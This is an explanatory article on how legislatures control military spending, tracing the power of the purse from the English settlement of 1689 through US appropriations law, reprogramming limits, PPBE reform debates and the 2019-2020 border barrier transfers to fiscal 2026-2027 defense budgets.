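# Appropriations control, reprogramming limits and secret budgets in military oversight

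## How legislatures grant money to armed forces

In most constitutional states, the executive commands the armed forces but cannot raise the money for them alone. The legislature votes the money and sets what it may buy, how much is available, when it expires and who may change the plan afterwards. Legislatures have for centuries used this power, which lawyers call the power of the purse, to try to govern soldiers they do not command. The United States has an unusually elaborate system, with controls that range from single lines in a budget table to bans on paying for a named war, and some of its budgets are secret. Other parliaments have their own versions. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose similar controls for AI developers, applied to funding and computing power instead of army pay.

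### The English settlement of 1689

Medieval English kings lived mostly on their own income, such as rents and feudal dues, and Parliament had little say in how they spent it. But they needed Parliament's consent for taxes, which they usually requested when they had a war to fight. *Protecting Congress’s Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* (Josh Chafetz, 2020) traces how Parliament used this need to gain control over spending. When Charles II sought another £1.25 million in 1665 for a war against the Dutch, Parliament granted it on the condition that money leave the Exchequer, the royal treasury, only on orders stating that it was for the war. The public could inspect the records. A year later Parliament allowed no more than £30,000 of a new poll tax to go to the king's guards, the first standing army, or permanent peacetime force, that an English king had maintained.

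Officials did not always spend money as Parliament had directed. In 1678 the House of Commons impeached the Earl of Danby, one of the king's chief ministers, on charges that included using money voted for disbanding an army to maintain it. He spent five years in the Tower of London. But punishment came after the fact, and restrictions on spending had little force against a king who had enough income of his own to stop calling Parliament. Charles II governed without one from 1681 until his death. In 1685 a friendly Parliament granted his brother, James II, revenues for life. James announced that he would keep his army, and when the Commons declined to take up his request for more money, he sent the members home for good.

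After the revolution that drove James out, Parliament tightened its control over the Crown's income. The Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed taxation and a peacetime standing army without Parliament's consent. Chafetz puts at least as much weight on the fiscal changes around it. Parliament replaced a perpetual tax on hearths with a land tax that it granted one year at a time, and it gave the new monarchs for four years the customs duties that earlier kings had received for life. The Mutiny Act made mutiny in the army a crime, but its penalties expired within a year, and Parliament renewed them annually for nearly two centuries. A monarch who wanted an army had to call Parliament or risk soldiers deserting without fear of punishment. The king could still decide how to use his troops, but the money and the penalties that kept the army disciplined lapsed unless Parliament voted to renew them.

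American colonists learned the method and used it against royal officials. Chafetz recounts that in 1722 the Massachusetts assembly forced out the commander of the royal army in the colony, who had not followed its orders, by refusing to vote any pay for him.

### The American clauses and Madison's claim

The Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law" and requires the government to publish a regular account of what it receives and spends. The Army Clause lets Congress raise and support armies, but no appropriation for that use may run longer than two years. The navy has no such limit because the framers reasoned that ships were meant for foreign threats and could not easily be used to oppress the population at home.

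The Appropriations Clause passed with little argument, but the two-year limit on army money was disputed. *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, recounts the debate. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts first proposed capping peacetime troops at "two or three thousand", which the convention voted down. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina then proposed limiting army money to one year, as in England, and a committee later proposed two. Gerry saw no reason for the longer term. Roger Sherman answered that it matched the two-year election cycle of the House of Representatives, and that Congress might not be sitting when a one-year grant ran out.

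During the fight over ratification, Patrick Henry warned that a president with an army could make himself king. James Madison replied that the people's representatives would control the purse. He had made a broader claim earlier, in *Federalist 58* (1788), where he called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution can give them. Madison was explaining there how the House could get its way against a reluctant Senate, not how to control an army. His model was the House of Commons, which had used its hold on money to reduce the powers of the other branches of government. He was arguing that whoever can refuse money can bargain for other things.

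The bargain depends on a believable threat to refuse money. An opponent of the Constitution who signed himself "Federal Farmer" thought the threat empty because Congress, once it had raised an army, would keep paying for it indefinitely. His prediction has held up fairly well. Congress has paid for a large permanent army since the Second World War, and no two-year deadline has ended it. Requiring renewal is still useful even if Congress never abolishes the army. Chafetz points out that either chamber can withhold money on its own, whereas a new law to halt something needs both chambers and either the president's signature or majorities large enough to override a veto. When a grant expires, those who want to continue an activity must therefore win approval for it.

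Executive lawyers have since narrowed the Army Clause. In 1904 the Solicitor General, considering whether the Army could promise patent royalties on guns beyond two years, interpreted "support" narrowly, to exclude arms and equipment. The Attorney General relied on his opinion in 1948 to allow longer appropriations for aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024). Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, an essay that calls for reviving the limit, criticizes the 1904 opinion for ignoring early practice, in which Congress funded pay, cannon and horses together in one short-term act. By the essay's own rough estimate, the share of military funding that complies with the older reading fell from about 83 to 68 percent in 2025, when Congress provided $156 billion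 that stays available for four years. This estimate is relevant only to readers who already reject the 1904 opinion.

The Constitution limits the duration of appropriations only for the army. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), a case about a civilian agency with standing funding, the Supreme Court held that an appropriation needs only an identified source of money and an identified purpose. Congress therefore sets the defense budget yearly mostly by custom, and it can vote to end that practice at any time.

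### What an appropriation fixes

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money. An authorization is a separate law that sets policy and approves programs but normally provides no money, so Congress can approve a weapon without funding it. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract. The payment itself, called an outlay, may come years later. Most spending limits apply at the moment of obligation because once an official has signed, the government owes the money and it is too late for the legislature to object to the payment.

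Every regular defense appropriation limits the purpose, time and amount of spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (2023). A single paragraph can set all three limits. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, the paragraph on Army National Guard personnel lists purposes (pay, allowances, clothing, travel) and provides $11,466,692,000. The bill sets aside $42,156,000 of this for the State Partnership Program, which pairs state Guard forces with foreign militaries. Of the set-aside, $6,323,000 would remain available until September 30, 2028. The rest of the money in the paragraph has no separate date and follows the bill's general term, the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027.

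### One dollar in fiscal 2026

Suppose the Defense Department (DoD) wanted a dollar in fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, for a research program that had never been funded. The department has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. The dates and sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

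The dollar starts in the president's budget request. By law the request is due on the first Monday in February, but the White House and DoD released this one in pieces between May 2 and June 26, 2025. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on June 12, before the full request was public, and the tables in its report compared the committee's figures with the previous year's funding instead of DoD's request. The full House passed the bill on July 18 by 221 votes to 209. The Senate committee approved a larger bill on July 31 by 26 votes to 3, but that bill went no further. The amount proposed for the research account, which would hold the new program's dollar, rose and fell during this process.

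| Stage | Whole bill, $ billion | Research account, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| DoD request, June 2025 | 831.2 | 142.0 |
| House bill, July 2025 | 832.0 | 147.7 |
| Senate committee bill, July 2025 | 852.5 | 140.5 |
| Final act, February 2026 | 839.2 | 145.9 |

Congress had enacted no appropriations by October 1, and the lapse lasted 42 days. DoD had to stop certain operations, but it had entered the year with $382.4 billion in unobligated, unexpired funds from earlier acts. It could keep committing that money to the purposes for which Congress had granted it. It could also take on obligations for some "excepted" activities before any new appropriation arrived. An older research program might be able to continue for weeks on its remaining balances, but the new program had none.

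On November 12 the president signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding going, usually at the previous year's rate. It ran through January 30, 2026, and prohibited new research programs, so the dollar remained unavailable even though most of DoD had money again. In January the House voted 341 to 88 for a new package that included the defense bill. The Senate amended the package and passed it 71 to 29 on January 30. Because the two chambers had not passed the same text, funding lapsed again the next day. The House accepted the Senate's version by 217 to 214 on February 3, and the president signed it that day, a third of the way through the fiscal year.

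After Congress enacts an appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, must apportion the money before an agency can use it. The *Budget Glossary* (2005) of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, defines an apportionment as a division of the available money by period (usually quarters), by activity or project, or by a combination of these. The agency may not obligate more than the apportioned amount, which keeps it from spending a year's money by spring and then asking Congress for more. If the budget office apportions money into a reserve, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to propose to Congress either delaying or cancelling it.

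DoD then divides its apportioned money into allotments for its own organizations. When a contracting officer signs a contract with a laboratory, the money is obligated. It becomes an outlay when the government pays the laboratory's bill for the work. After Congress's last vote, at enactment, executive officials make the choices within the three limits, and Congress has to rely on what it wrote into the law and what DoD reports back.

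### Four things that "discipline" can mean

People who say that money disciplines a military may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A legislature may use conditions on a grant to direct what the force does. Parliament did this when it restricted the money it granted in 1665 to the Dutch war, and Senate drafters do it on a small scale when they reserve part of the Guard's pay account for foreign partnerships.

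Control may also mean stopping what the legislature did not approve. By that measure, the results in fiscal 2026 were mixed. The ban on new research programs was precise and blocked a whole class of activity, but because it applied to every new program regardless of merit, it also held up programs that both chambers wanted. The lapse in appropriations was a blunter refusal of new money, yet it left DoD with hundreds of billions of dollars to commit.

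A third meaning is the prevention of waste and loose accounting. Joseph Story wrote in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833) that the object of the Appropriations Clause was "regularity, punctuality, and fidelity" in spending. Apportionment serves the same purpose. An army can meet this standard while fighting a war that the legislature opposes.

Legislatures can also use their control of money to learn what the armed forces are doing, because officials who need a grant have to explain their activities. The House defense subcommittee held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions while it prepared the fiscal 2026 bill. Members may learn things too late to change anything, as the Commons found with Danby's army, but they could hardly direct or stop a program they had never heard of.

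A line item, a transfer rule or a secret budget may do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so each has to be judged on all four.

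## Line items, account types and the budget reform debate

How closely an appropriation controls an armed force depends partly on how finely the legislature divides the money. A parliament could vote one sum for a whole army, or separate sums for pay, food and each model of gun. Under a single sum, officials can buy more guns and less food without asking anyone, while separate sums require them to ask, or at least explain. American defense budgets set broad amounts for running the forces and very detailed ones for weapons, and DoD has been asking Congress to make the weapons amounts broader.

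### Accounts, lines and program elements

The least detailed amounts appear in the statute. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 gives the "Military Personnel, Army" account a single sum of $56,052,343,000.

More detailed amounts appear in tables outside the statute. The appropriations committees print these tables in the reports that accompany their bills, and the two chambers agree on a final set in a joint explanatory statement for the finished act. The tables follow lists that DoD submits with its budget request, chiefly the P-1 for procurement and the R-1 for research. Each line gives the amount for one program, though some lines hide classified programs. The text of a report can also include instructions that set aside part of a lump sum for a named program, according to the Congressional Research Service.

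DoD explains how it plans to spend the money in each budget line in its justification books. A research line is usually one program element, DoD's unit for a group of related projects, and the book divides the element into projects with schedules and costs. According to DoD's *FY 2026 President’s Budget Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming* (2025), a collection of its reform requests, the department produces more than 60,000 pages of this material a year.

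Congress wants this detail mostly for weapons. The joint statement for fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, defines a "program, project, and activity" as the most specific item in the act, the reports, the classified annexes or DoD's lists. For personnel and for operation and maintenance, however, the whole account counts as one. A single model of radio can therefore be its own program, while the Army's main operating account, for which DoD requested about $59 billion, is one activity. DoD divides operating money into groups in another list, the O-1, and the committees limit moves between those groups, but officials still have more discretion over operating money than over weapons money.

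### Which layers bind in law

In 1974 House and Senate negotiators agreed to give the Navy $20 million toward a cheaper fighter. They wrote in their conference report that the Navy could use the money only to adapt whichever new fighter the Air Force selected. The Air Force chose the F-16, but the Navy then chose the F-18, a descendant of the aircraft that had lost the Air Force competition. LTV Aerospace, which had proposed a carrier version of the F-16, protested to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO.

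LTV argued that the Navy's choice of the F-18 violated the appropriation act because the aircraft was neither derived from the F-16 nor common with it. According to *NACF LTV Award Protest*, the company also argued that even if the choice was lawful, it was void as against public policy because it contradicted the conference report.

The Comptroller General rejected the protest in October 1975. According to the summary of his decision in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the law did not oblige the Navy to spend the money as the report directed. He began with the act itself, which gave the Navy a lump sum for research and did not mention the F-16. Congress can write a restriction into an act when it wants a binding one. A condition that appears only in a report is therefore a statement of what members expect, and an agency that ignores it breaks no law, though it may damage its relations with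 the committees.

The Supreme Court took the same view in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump sum to run a program for disabled children in the Southwest, and congressional committees had repeatedly expressed approval of it. The agency ended the program in 1985 to use the staff elsewhere, and families sued. The justices unanimously held that courts cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum, as long as the agency spends the money on purposes the statute allows. The reasoning covers any lump sum, including those for weapons.

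Congress can make a table binding by writing it into law, and it has done so for part of the defense tables. Section 8006 of recent defense acts requires DoD to carry out increases above its request as if the tables were printed in the act. The fiscal 2026 statement refers DoD to that section for the treatment of increases. A line that Congress has raised therefore has firmer legal backing than one it funded as requested.

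For the remaining lines, the committees rely largely on DoD's need to return for money every year, which has usually been enough. *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, describes how informal committee control has persisted despite decades of objections from administrations on constitutional grounds. In fiscal 2025, when DoD ran all year on a continuing resolution, the committees still gave it funding tables through consultations, according to CRS.

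DoD can spend money within the line item Congress set and still fail to produce what Congress wanted. For fiscal 2025 Congress provided $453.8 million for the F/A-XX, a planned Navy fighter, on the assumption that DoD would award a development contract in March 2025. DoD did not award the contract and instead spent nearly all of the money on extending existing ones, which in the appropriators' judgment achieved little.

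### Colors of money

Accounts also differ by type. Officials call the types "colors of money", and each has its own permitted uses and its own period in which DoD may make new obligations. After that period ends, DoD has five more years to pay bills on obligations it has already made.

| Type of account | Usual lifetime | Use in a drone program |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 1 year | Pay of the soldiers who fly the drones |
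| Operation and maintenance | 1 year | Training, fuel, repairs |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 2 years | Designing and testing a new version |
| Procurement | 3 years (5 for ships) | Buying finished drones |

Suppose the Army has $30 million in fiscal 2026 to develop a better navigation system for a small drone, $50 million to buy the current model and $10 million to keep existing drones flying. The program has one manager and one supplier, but its money comes from three separate accounts. The operating money expires on September 30, 2026, the research money a year later and the procurement money a year after that. If the navigation work runs late and the Army wants to buy more of the current model instead, the manager cannot simply use the research money for the purchase.

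In April an enemy starts jamming the drone's radio link. The supplier's engineers can write an update for $6 million. Part of the code repairs the link, and part lets the drone find its way home without one. DoD has traditionally paid for software fixes from operating money and for new capabilities from research money. Because the engineers are writing one body of code, the manager must either split the bill between the two accounts on some defensible basis or call the whole job a repair or a new capability. Drones still on the production line also need the update, which brings in procurement money. If the manager chooses wrongly, DoD has used money outside its legal purpose, and correcting the mistake can reveal that the proper account never had enough to cover the work. If the right account is already empty, the manager has to get money moved into it.

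To remedy this, DoD proposed a clause that would let any of the three accounts pay for a software program throughout its life. DoD describes the delay under present rules as substantial, but gives no figures for how long such updates wait or how often they are delayed. The clause would also weaken congressional oversight in a way the drone example does not show. Congress sets amounts in the least detail in operating accounts. If operating money could pay for developing new software, DoD could start a sizeable project in a $59 billion account without the separate research line that would normally bring it to the committees' attention.

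### A budget two years ahead

DoD ordinarily gets more money into an account by requesting it in the next budget, which takes about two years. It prepares its budget through planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), a process that goes back to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s. In planning, the Secretary's office sets priorities. In programming, the military services turn those priorities into five-year programs with costs, and the Secretary's staff reviews them. In budgeting, DoD turns the first of those years into a detailed request to Congress. In execution, it spends the money and reviews the results.

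Planning for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, starts around the beginning of 2026. The services submit their programs that summer, the Secretary's office settles disputes in the autumn, and the president's request is due in February 2027. An Army office that discovers the jamming in April 2026 may still get a new item into the service's program. If it misses the summer deadline, it normally has to wait for fiscal 2029. A late appropriation, like the one for fiscal 2026, can then delay a new program for months more.

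Congress causes only the last part of this wait. Before that, the proposal moves between offices inside DoD for more than a year, under rules most of which the Secretary can change without a vote in Congress.

### The case for reform

Congress created the Commission on PPBE Reform in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, and the commission published its final report in March 2024. It recommended replacing PPBE with a new system and reorganizing the budget around military capabilities instead of colors of money. It also proposed smaller changes that could come sooner. The case for them rests on roughly five premises:

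1. Threats and technology change faster than a two-year budget process can follow.
2. Software and similar products do not pass in sequence from research to purchase to upkeep.
3. Money that expires after one year encourages officials to hold it back and then spend it in a hurry.
4. Budget lines have multiplied, and the amounts that DoD may move between them without asking have not kept up with the growth of the budget.
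5. Congress can allow more flexibility without losing oversight.

The example of the jammed drone supports the claims about speed and software. Appropriators do not dispute that war now moves quickly, and they cite the pace of innovation in Ukraine themselves.

The argument about expiring money is also plausible. Commanders don't know until late in the year how large some bills will be, such as those for utilities or for moving families between bases. They keep a reserve to avoid overspending, and in September they must find a use for what is left or lose it. The commission wanted operating money to last longer, so DoD asked Congress to make about 5 percent of it available for two years, which came to $2.9 billion for the Army's main operating account. The change would let a manager refuse a poor purchase in September. It would also let DoD carry money past the point at which Congress now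 decides again, slightly weakening the annual renewal that Parliament fought for in 1689.

DoD agrees that the number of budget lines has grown over the past decade and says this came from separating programs to keep specific projects visible. The commission suggested that DoD and the committees review the lines group by group over five to ten years and merge those that no longer need to be separate.

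The claim that oversight would not suffer is the weakest of the five. The commission argued that raising reprogramming limits in line with the growth of each type of account since 2003 would only restore the discretion DoD had then. DoD's discretion has shrunk relative to the budget, but that does not show that the committees had the right amount of control in 2003, or that they can follow larger sums just as easily now that the total has grown.

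### What appropriators granted and refused for fiscal 2026

In their main reply, the appropriators challenged an assumption that reformers mostly take for granted, that Congress's rules are what delay DoD. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of weapons buying and told DoD to seek more budget flexibility. The appropriators wrote in the fiscal 2026 joint statement that his reforms were internal matters and that DoD should show progress on them before asking for new authority. They added that when DoD requests permission to move a large sum, the committees spend much of the time waiting for DoD to justify it. If the justification came with the request, decisions would be faster under the existing rules.

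This is a good objection, but the appropriators gave no figures for the waiting time, and DoD gave none for its software delays. The appropriators were also defending their own power. Independent data on where such requests wait, and for how long, would settle more of this dispute than either side's statements have.

The clearest refusal concerned the Army's "agile funding" request, which covered drones, counter-drone defenses and electronic warfare. DoD's draft clause would have let the Army move money among the budget lines of a designated group, with 15 days' advance notice to Congress only when the moves for one program exceeded $50 million in procurement or $25 million in research. The Senate Appropriations Committee and its House counterpart rejected the request, which they described as raising a notification threshold from $15 million. The draft went further than that, because it would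 have let the Army go ahead after notifying Congress unless Congress stopped it, whereas under current practice the Army needs the committees' consent for a move above the threshold. The appropriators argued that moving money during the year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and manufacturers, and they discouraged DoD from submitting such requests again.

The same appropriators approved all 13 line consolidations the Army had requested. They noted that these did not increase the Army's authority to move money between lines, which is true, but the consolidations still give it more flexibility. If a $30 million drone line and a $20 million jammer line become one $50 million line, the Army can spend the whole amount on jammers without moving money between lines, unless Congress adds a condition. The difference between this decision and the one on agile funding seems to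 be timing. Congress sees a proposed merger in the budget request, with a table matching old lines to new ones, and can reject it before providing the money, whereas agile funding would have let the Army change the plan after the vote.

DoD had already run several software pilot programs that pay for all stages of the work with one color of money. Federal News Network reported that lawmakers hesitated to extend the approach because DoD had not supplied enough data to show that it worked better than ordinary accounts. The joint statement found no "new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for moving to a single color of money, and called changes to the appropriations structure premature. That standard is fair for a permanent change but hard to meet with a few pilots, since DoD would have to show that the programs sped up because of the account and not because of better managers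 or easier software.

The fiscal 2026 statement also shows what the committees lose when Congress provides money without line items. A separate law of July 2025 had provided about $23 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, within a larger sum that DoD later divided among lines. DoD did not give the committees complete budget details or a final design. The committees reported that they could not properly assess how much money was available for individual parts of the system. They ordered a line-level spending plan within 60 days, more to find out what the program contained than to control it.

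### The fiscal 2027 drafts

The Army has kept to the option that Congress left open. For fiscal 2027, it merged about half of the budget lines in its command-and-control portfolio, which covers the systems commanders use to share information and give orders, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, dated November 2026, leaves the fiscal 2026 answer in place, and a committee draft could not overturn it alone. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee credits the administration with a modest improvement in sending budget details on time and adds several reporting requirements. Its larger complaint is that the administration again requested one-time money outside the annual bill for core programs. The draft moves nearly $69 billion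 of that money into regular appropriations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that DoD has defended one-time money partly by saying it offers more flexibility. The committee responded that almost a year after Congress passed the July 2025 law, DoD had obligated only half of the money in it, a slower pace than for regular appropriations. DoD had more say over how to divide that money among lines and about four years to use it. Its slow pace counts against the idea that looser terms are enough to make DoD faster, although the four-year deadline also gave officials less reason to hurry.

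## Transfers, reprogramming and committee approval

Some of DoD's spending plan is out of date by the time Congress provides the money. Fuel prices rise, recruiting falls short or a shipyard starts late, so one budget line has money to spare while another runs out. Congress lets DoD move limited sums on its own and expects it to ask four committees for approval before moving larger ones. DoD usually asks, although it does not believe the law requires it to. In 2019 and 2020, it moved billions of dollars to build barriers on the Mexican border without asking the committees first.

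### What the law allows

A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another, while reprogramming moves it between uses within one account. DoD calls both "reprogramming actions", but an agency needs a statute's permission only for transfers. It can reprogram without one because Congress usually fixes only the account's total in the appropriations act itself.

Suppose the Army wants more money for the drone research line in the earlier example. Taking it from another Army research line would be reprogramming. Taking it from the line that buys finished drones would be a transfer, because research and procurement are separate accounts. Money that expires at different times is also kept in separate accounts, even when its purpose is the same. The Department of Defense's March 2026 request, *Reprogramming Action* (2026), proposed moving $200 million from a two-year account for defense-wide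 operating costs to a one-year account for the same purpose.

The standing rules are in section 2214 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. McGarry (2020) explains in *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* that DoD may move money only to a higher-priority item, that the need must come from "unforeseen military requirements", and that Congress must not have denied money for the item. DoD must also notify Congress promptly of each transfer, but the section does not require approval from Congress or its committees.

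The annual defense appropriation act permits transfers and sets ceilings on them that, unlike the committees' approval, are law. Section 8005 limits general transfer authority, the total that DoD may move between accounts that year for military purposes other than construction. The Office of Management and Budget must approve each use of this authority. For fiscal 2020 the ceiling was $4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), and a separate section let DoD transfer another $2 billion of war funding.

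DoD first judges whether a need meets the section 2214 test, and it interprets the test broadly. Its request forms include a standard paragraph affirming that the money will meet unforeseen military requirements. In fiscal 2026 the Department of War's *Reprogramming Action* on reserve personnel used that paragraph for a package that included $30 million in contributions to reservists' retirement savings, because participation had exceeded what DoD had budgeted for. This cost may well have been hard to foresee, but its only military connection was that the savers were reservists.

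### From the baseline report to the committees' answer

Within 60 days of the act becoming law, DoD must send Congress a report, form DD 1414, that lists the starting amount for each budget line as a baseline for measuring changes. DoD may not move money before submitting the report unless the Secretary of Defense certifies an emergency. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) is dated February 25, about three weeks after the act became law.

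DoD can move small sums within an account without permission. For fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's joint statement sets the limit at $15 million for a line in the personnel or operating accounts. For a line in the procurement or research accounts, the limit is $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. The limit applies to the year's total moves into or out of a line, so DoD cannot avoid it by splitting a large move into small ones.

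Twenty percent of the $30 million drone research line is $6 million, the price of the software update the supplier offered. Suppose the Army charges the whole update to research and takes the money from a $100 million radio research line, which has a limit of $15 million. It can move the $6 million without prior approval. If the price rises to $6.1 million, the Army needs approval. It would also need approval for the original $6 million if it had already added $100,000 to the drone line that year. If the Army took the money from drone purchases instead, it would need approval even for $1 million, because that move would use general transfer authority.

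Some moves of money within an account need approval whatever their size. DoD needs approval before it starts or cancels a program or buys more of a major item, such as an aircraft or a ship. It also needs approval before it changes a "congressional special interest item", a line that Congress has raised, cut or reserved for a stated use.

DoD's comptroller, its chief budget official, sends these requests on form DD 1415-1 to the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Appropriations and Armed Services committees. Requests for specific needs usually go out monthly. DoD also gathers many requests into one omnibus package, which for fiscal 2026 was due by June 30. Each committee can approve, deny or adjust an amount, and DoD normally waits for the committees' answers before moving any money. It later reports the status of its programs on form DD 1416, quarterly for procurement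 and research and annually for personnel and operations.

In fiscal 2026, a single committee changed DoD's plan for reserve personnel funds without a vote of either chamber. DoD had asked to move $974.7 million among the training and pay lines of the Army and Air Force reserves and the National Guard. Part of the money was available because the autumn lapse in appropriations had kept Army reservists from drilling. The Senate Armed Services Committee refused $32.4 million for extra training and active-duty days in the Air National Guard, which DoD had justified as support for "real-world operations". The marked-up form shows a new total of $942.3 million, with the Air National Guard's increase for that line cut from $59.4 million to $27 million.

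Committee approval may not be the last step in a transfer, because the budget office has to reflect the transfer in its apportionments. OpenOMB's *Department of Defense Working Capital Funds* records an apportionment change in mid-2026 for a $970 million transfer that DoD had submitted as a prior-approval request.

### Why approval is a custom

The rule that DoD must wait for the committees comes from its own Financial Management Regulation. McGarry reports that DoD does not consider the rule legally binding, and Congress might not be able to make it so because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down part of an immigration law that let either chamber of Congress overturn the Attorney General's decision to allow a deportable person to stay. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting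 it to the president. By the same reasoning, a committee cannot veto an official's decision either.

Congress can still lawfully control transfers by lowering the ceiling on them, banning a particular use of the money, or requiring DoD to give notice and wait a set number of days. But the committees have no legal power to refuse an individual transfer that a statute allows.

Some observers nevertheless consider the committees' approval binding in practice, because DoD has to return for money every year. They reason that DoD gains only once by ignoring a refusal, but the committees can punish it for years by lowering its transfer ceiling and reprogramming thresholds or by cutting its programs. Officials who want to keep their flexibility in future years therefore do better to accept an occasional refusal.

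The committees' threat to lower the transfer ceiling works only if the person who decides to defy them cares about next year's bill. A comptroller does, but a president may care more about a campaign promise. The threat also has to be believable. Lowering the ceiling takes an act of Congress, which the president can veto, and it would hamper the armed forces, which the committees want to support.

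The ordinary record fits the argument quite well. From fiscal 1999 through 2019, DoD published 2,233 completed actions, excluding moves below the threshold, and McGarry found that 581 of them went through prior approval. Another 1,168 were internal reprogrammings, which don't need the committees' consent because they don't change the purpose of the money. These counts leave out plans that DoD dropped because it expected a refusal, so they may understate the committees' influence. Most of the actions counted were also routine, and DoD had little reason to risk a fight over them.

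### The border barrier transfers

The hard case came in 2019, when Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border after a 35-day partial government shutdown. President Donald Trump had wanted $5.7 billion. He signed the bill in February, declared a national emergency the same day, and turned to DoD's budget for more money.

| Period | Amount, $ billion | Statute used |
|---|---|---|
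| 2019, two transfers | 2.5 | Section 284, support for counter-drug work |
| 2019, a separate set | 3.6 | Section 2808, construction in a national emergency |
| February 2020 | 3.8 | Section 284 |

Section 284 lets DoD help other agencies block drug smuggling, including by building fences, but provides no money, so DoD used its annual transfer authority to fund the work. In February 2020, for example, it moved $3.8 billion from procurement programs to the Army's main operating account so the Army Corps of Engineers could build barriers and roads. Section 2808 instead allowed DoD, during the emergency, to redirect construction money it had not yet committed, without using general transfer authority.

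According to McGarry's analysis, the section 284 transfers met DoD's own criteria for prior approval because they used general transfer authority and exceeded the thresholds. DoD notified Congress but did not seek approval. It labeled each transfer a "reprogramming action", a category it had not used for any completed move since at least fiscal 1999. The Democratic chairs of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee refused the first transfer in writing in March 2019, but DoD went ahead. In 2020 the senior Republican on Armed Services, Mac Thornberry, also objected that DoD was overriding Congress's constitutional authority.

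In response to the charge that Congress had already denied the money, the administration argued that Congress had refused some of what the Department of Homeland Security wanted for barriers, but had never considered and rejected a DoD item for counter-drug fencing. This reading makes the rule against funding denied items easy to evade, because an administration could revive almost any refused project by having another department pay for it.

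The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and a coalition of border communities sued in *Sierra Club v. Trump*, and a federal judge blocked the spending. In July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let it resume. The majority's brief order held that the government had made a sufficient case, at that stage, that these plaintiffs had no right to have a court review whether DoD had complied with section 8005. The order did not decide whether the transfers were lawful. The government had argued that section 8005 governs dealings between Congress and DoD and does not protect people's enjoyment of the desert.

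A federal appeals court disagreed in June 2020. It held that the plaintiffs could sue, and it ruled against the transfers because the barriers were not an unforeseen military requirement. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but President Joe Biden stopped construction in January 2021, and the justices set the ruling aside without deciding the case. In a separate suit brought by the House, a trial judge held that the House had no standing. An appeals court partly reversed him, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside too once the dispute was over. It is still unclear who, if anyone, can get a court to enforce the limits on transfers.

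The committees could then respond only through the next year's bill, and they achieved little. The House passed bills to cut DoD's transfer authority for fiscal 2020, but the Senate did not. As part of a wider budget deal, congressional leaders and the White House agreed to leave the authority unchanged, and the final act kept the combined ceiling at $6 billion. Its explanatory statement did lower the reprogramming thresholds, from $20 million for procurement and $15 million for operations to $10 million for both. This made hundreds of small decisions more cumbersome for program managers who had nothing to do with the border. It didn't stop the administration from moving the $3.8 billion less than two months after Congress passed the act.

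The custom failed, as its logic would predict, because the president valued the barriers more than DoD's good relations with the committees and one chamber would not join in a serious punishment. DoD later returned to the custom. By fiscal 2026 the thresholds were back up to $15 million, and DoD was again submitting requests and accepting cuts made by a single committee. The episode suggests that the custom can restrain DoD in its routine business but does little to stop a president determined to spend.

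### The $4.3 billion request of June 2026

DoD returned to the committees in the summer of 2026, after the war with Iran and other unplanned operations had strained its budget. Its 47-page omnibus request, dated June 29, sought to shift about $4.3 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B to pay for increasing operation and personnel costs* (2026) reports that most of the money would go to personnel, including $1.1 billion each for the Army and the Army National Guard, $717 million for the Air Force and $569 million for the Navy.

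To pay for this, DoD proposed taking $612 million from its budget line for ocean surveillance ships, because construction of the first ship was running late. It also proposed cutting funds for weapons it still wanted. The Army would buy four fewer air-defense vehicles, saving $74 million, and the Air Force would give up $191 million from the F-35 fighter line.

The request showed the committees in unusual detail which programs DoD was willing to cut, but gave less detail about why. DoD cited "emergent mobilization and training requirements" but did not specify how much of the increase came from the war, so a member who wanted to question the war's cost would have had to press DoD for the figure.

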